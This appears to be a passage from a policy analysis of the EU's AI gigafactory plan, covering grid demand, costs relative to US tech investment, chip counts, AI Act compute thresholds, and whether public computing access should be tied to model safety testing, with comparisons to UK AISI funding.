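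Supplying electricity to these sites is mainly a local problem. The Portuguese government has promised its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes. If the site drew close to 260 megawatts all year, it would use about 2.3 terawatt-hours, more than 4% of Portugal's present consumption. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres together to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. Bidders must explain how they would reduce the load on the grid at peak times, when an operator could pause a training run for an hour but not a service that a hospital is using.

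Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole €30 billion gigafactory plan (about $35 billion at $1.15 to the euro) in less than three weeks. The figure covers their investment worldwide and includes more than AI, but the EU clearly can't outspend them.

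AI gigafactories might be useful to the EU even if they don't help it catch the leading developers. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced chips for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one, so seven sites would have at least 600,000. That would provide a great deal of computing power for European scientists and companies that now have to queue or rent from abroad. The plan is much less promising as a way to catch up, because xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024 and the first gigafactory may not open until late 2028.

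### Testing as a condition, and testing as a purchase

The Commission promises in its announcement that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on "data protection, safety, security and ethics". The announcement doesn't name a test that a customer must pass. EuroHPC JU's summary of the call sets out requirements for processors, power, and energy and water efficiency, but doesn't mention model testing.

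The AI Act would cover many of the models anyway. A large site with 100,000 chips would reach the act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Any customer that trained a frontier model there and sold it in the EU would have to test it, though a customer that kept the model for its own research might not.

The public authorities could close this gap through their contracts with the sites. For example, the contracts could require any customer that trains a model above the threshold to give evaluators access before using the model internally. Some commercial customers would go elsewhere, which matters if demand is already doubtful. The authorities could more easily impose the condition on projects that use the publicly purchased hours, because taxpayers help fund those projects.

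Britain pays for testing and computing from the same settlement, but the published summary lists them separately and doesn't make the use of public computers depend on a safety test. DSIT's plans show UK AISI's modest funding falling from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. With inflation at 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first, while the institute would probably have more models to test and longer tasks to set them.

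At €1.15 to the pound, the €4 billion for a gigafactory would fund UK AISI for about 58 years. The institute gives ministers independent evidence about American models, sometimes before release, and its budget also supports grants to researchers and non-profit organisations outside government. But it depends on the developers' consent and couldn't keep a model available if the US government blocked access to it. A gigafactory would still work after such a block if its users had a model to run, but somebody would also have to pay for evaluators to find out whether that model was dangerous.

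Governments worried about security would probably do better to spend on evaluators first, because a small team can inform decisions about models that millions of people already use. Evaluators also need computers, especially to test open-weight models without a developer's help. The EU could give its AI Office a reserved share of the computing hours it buys. Even 1% of a large gigafactory would be about 1,000 chips.
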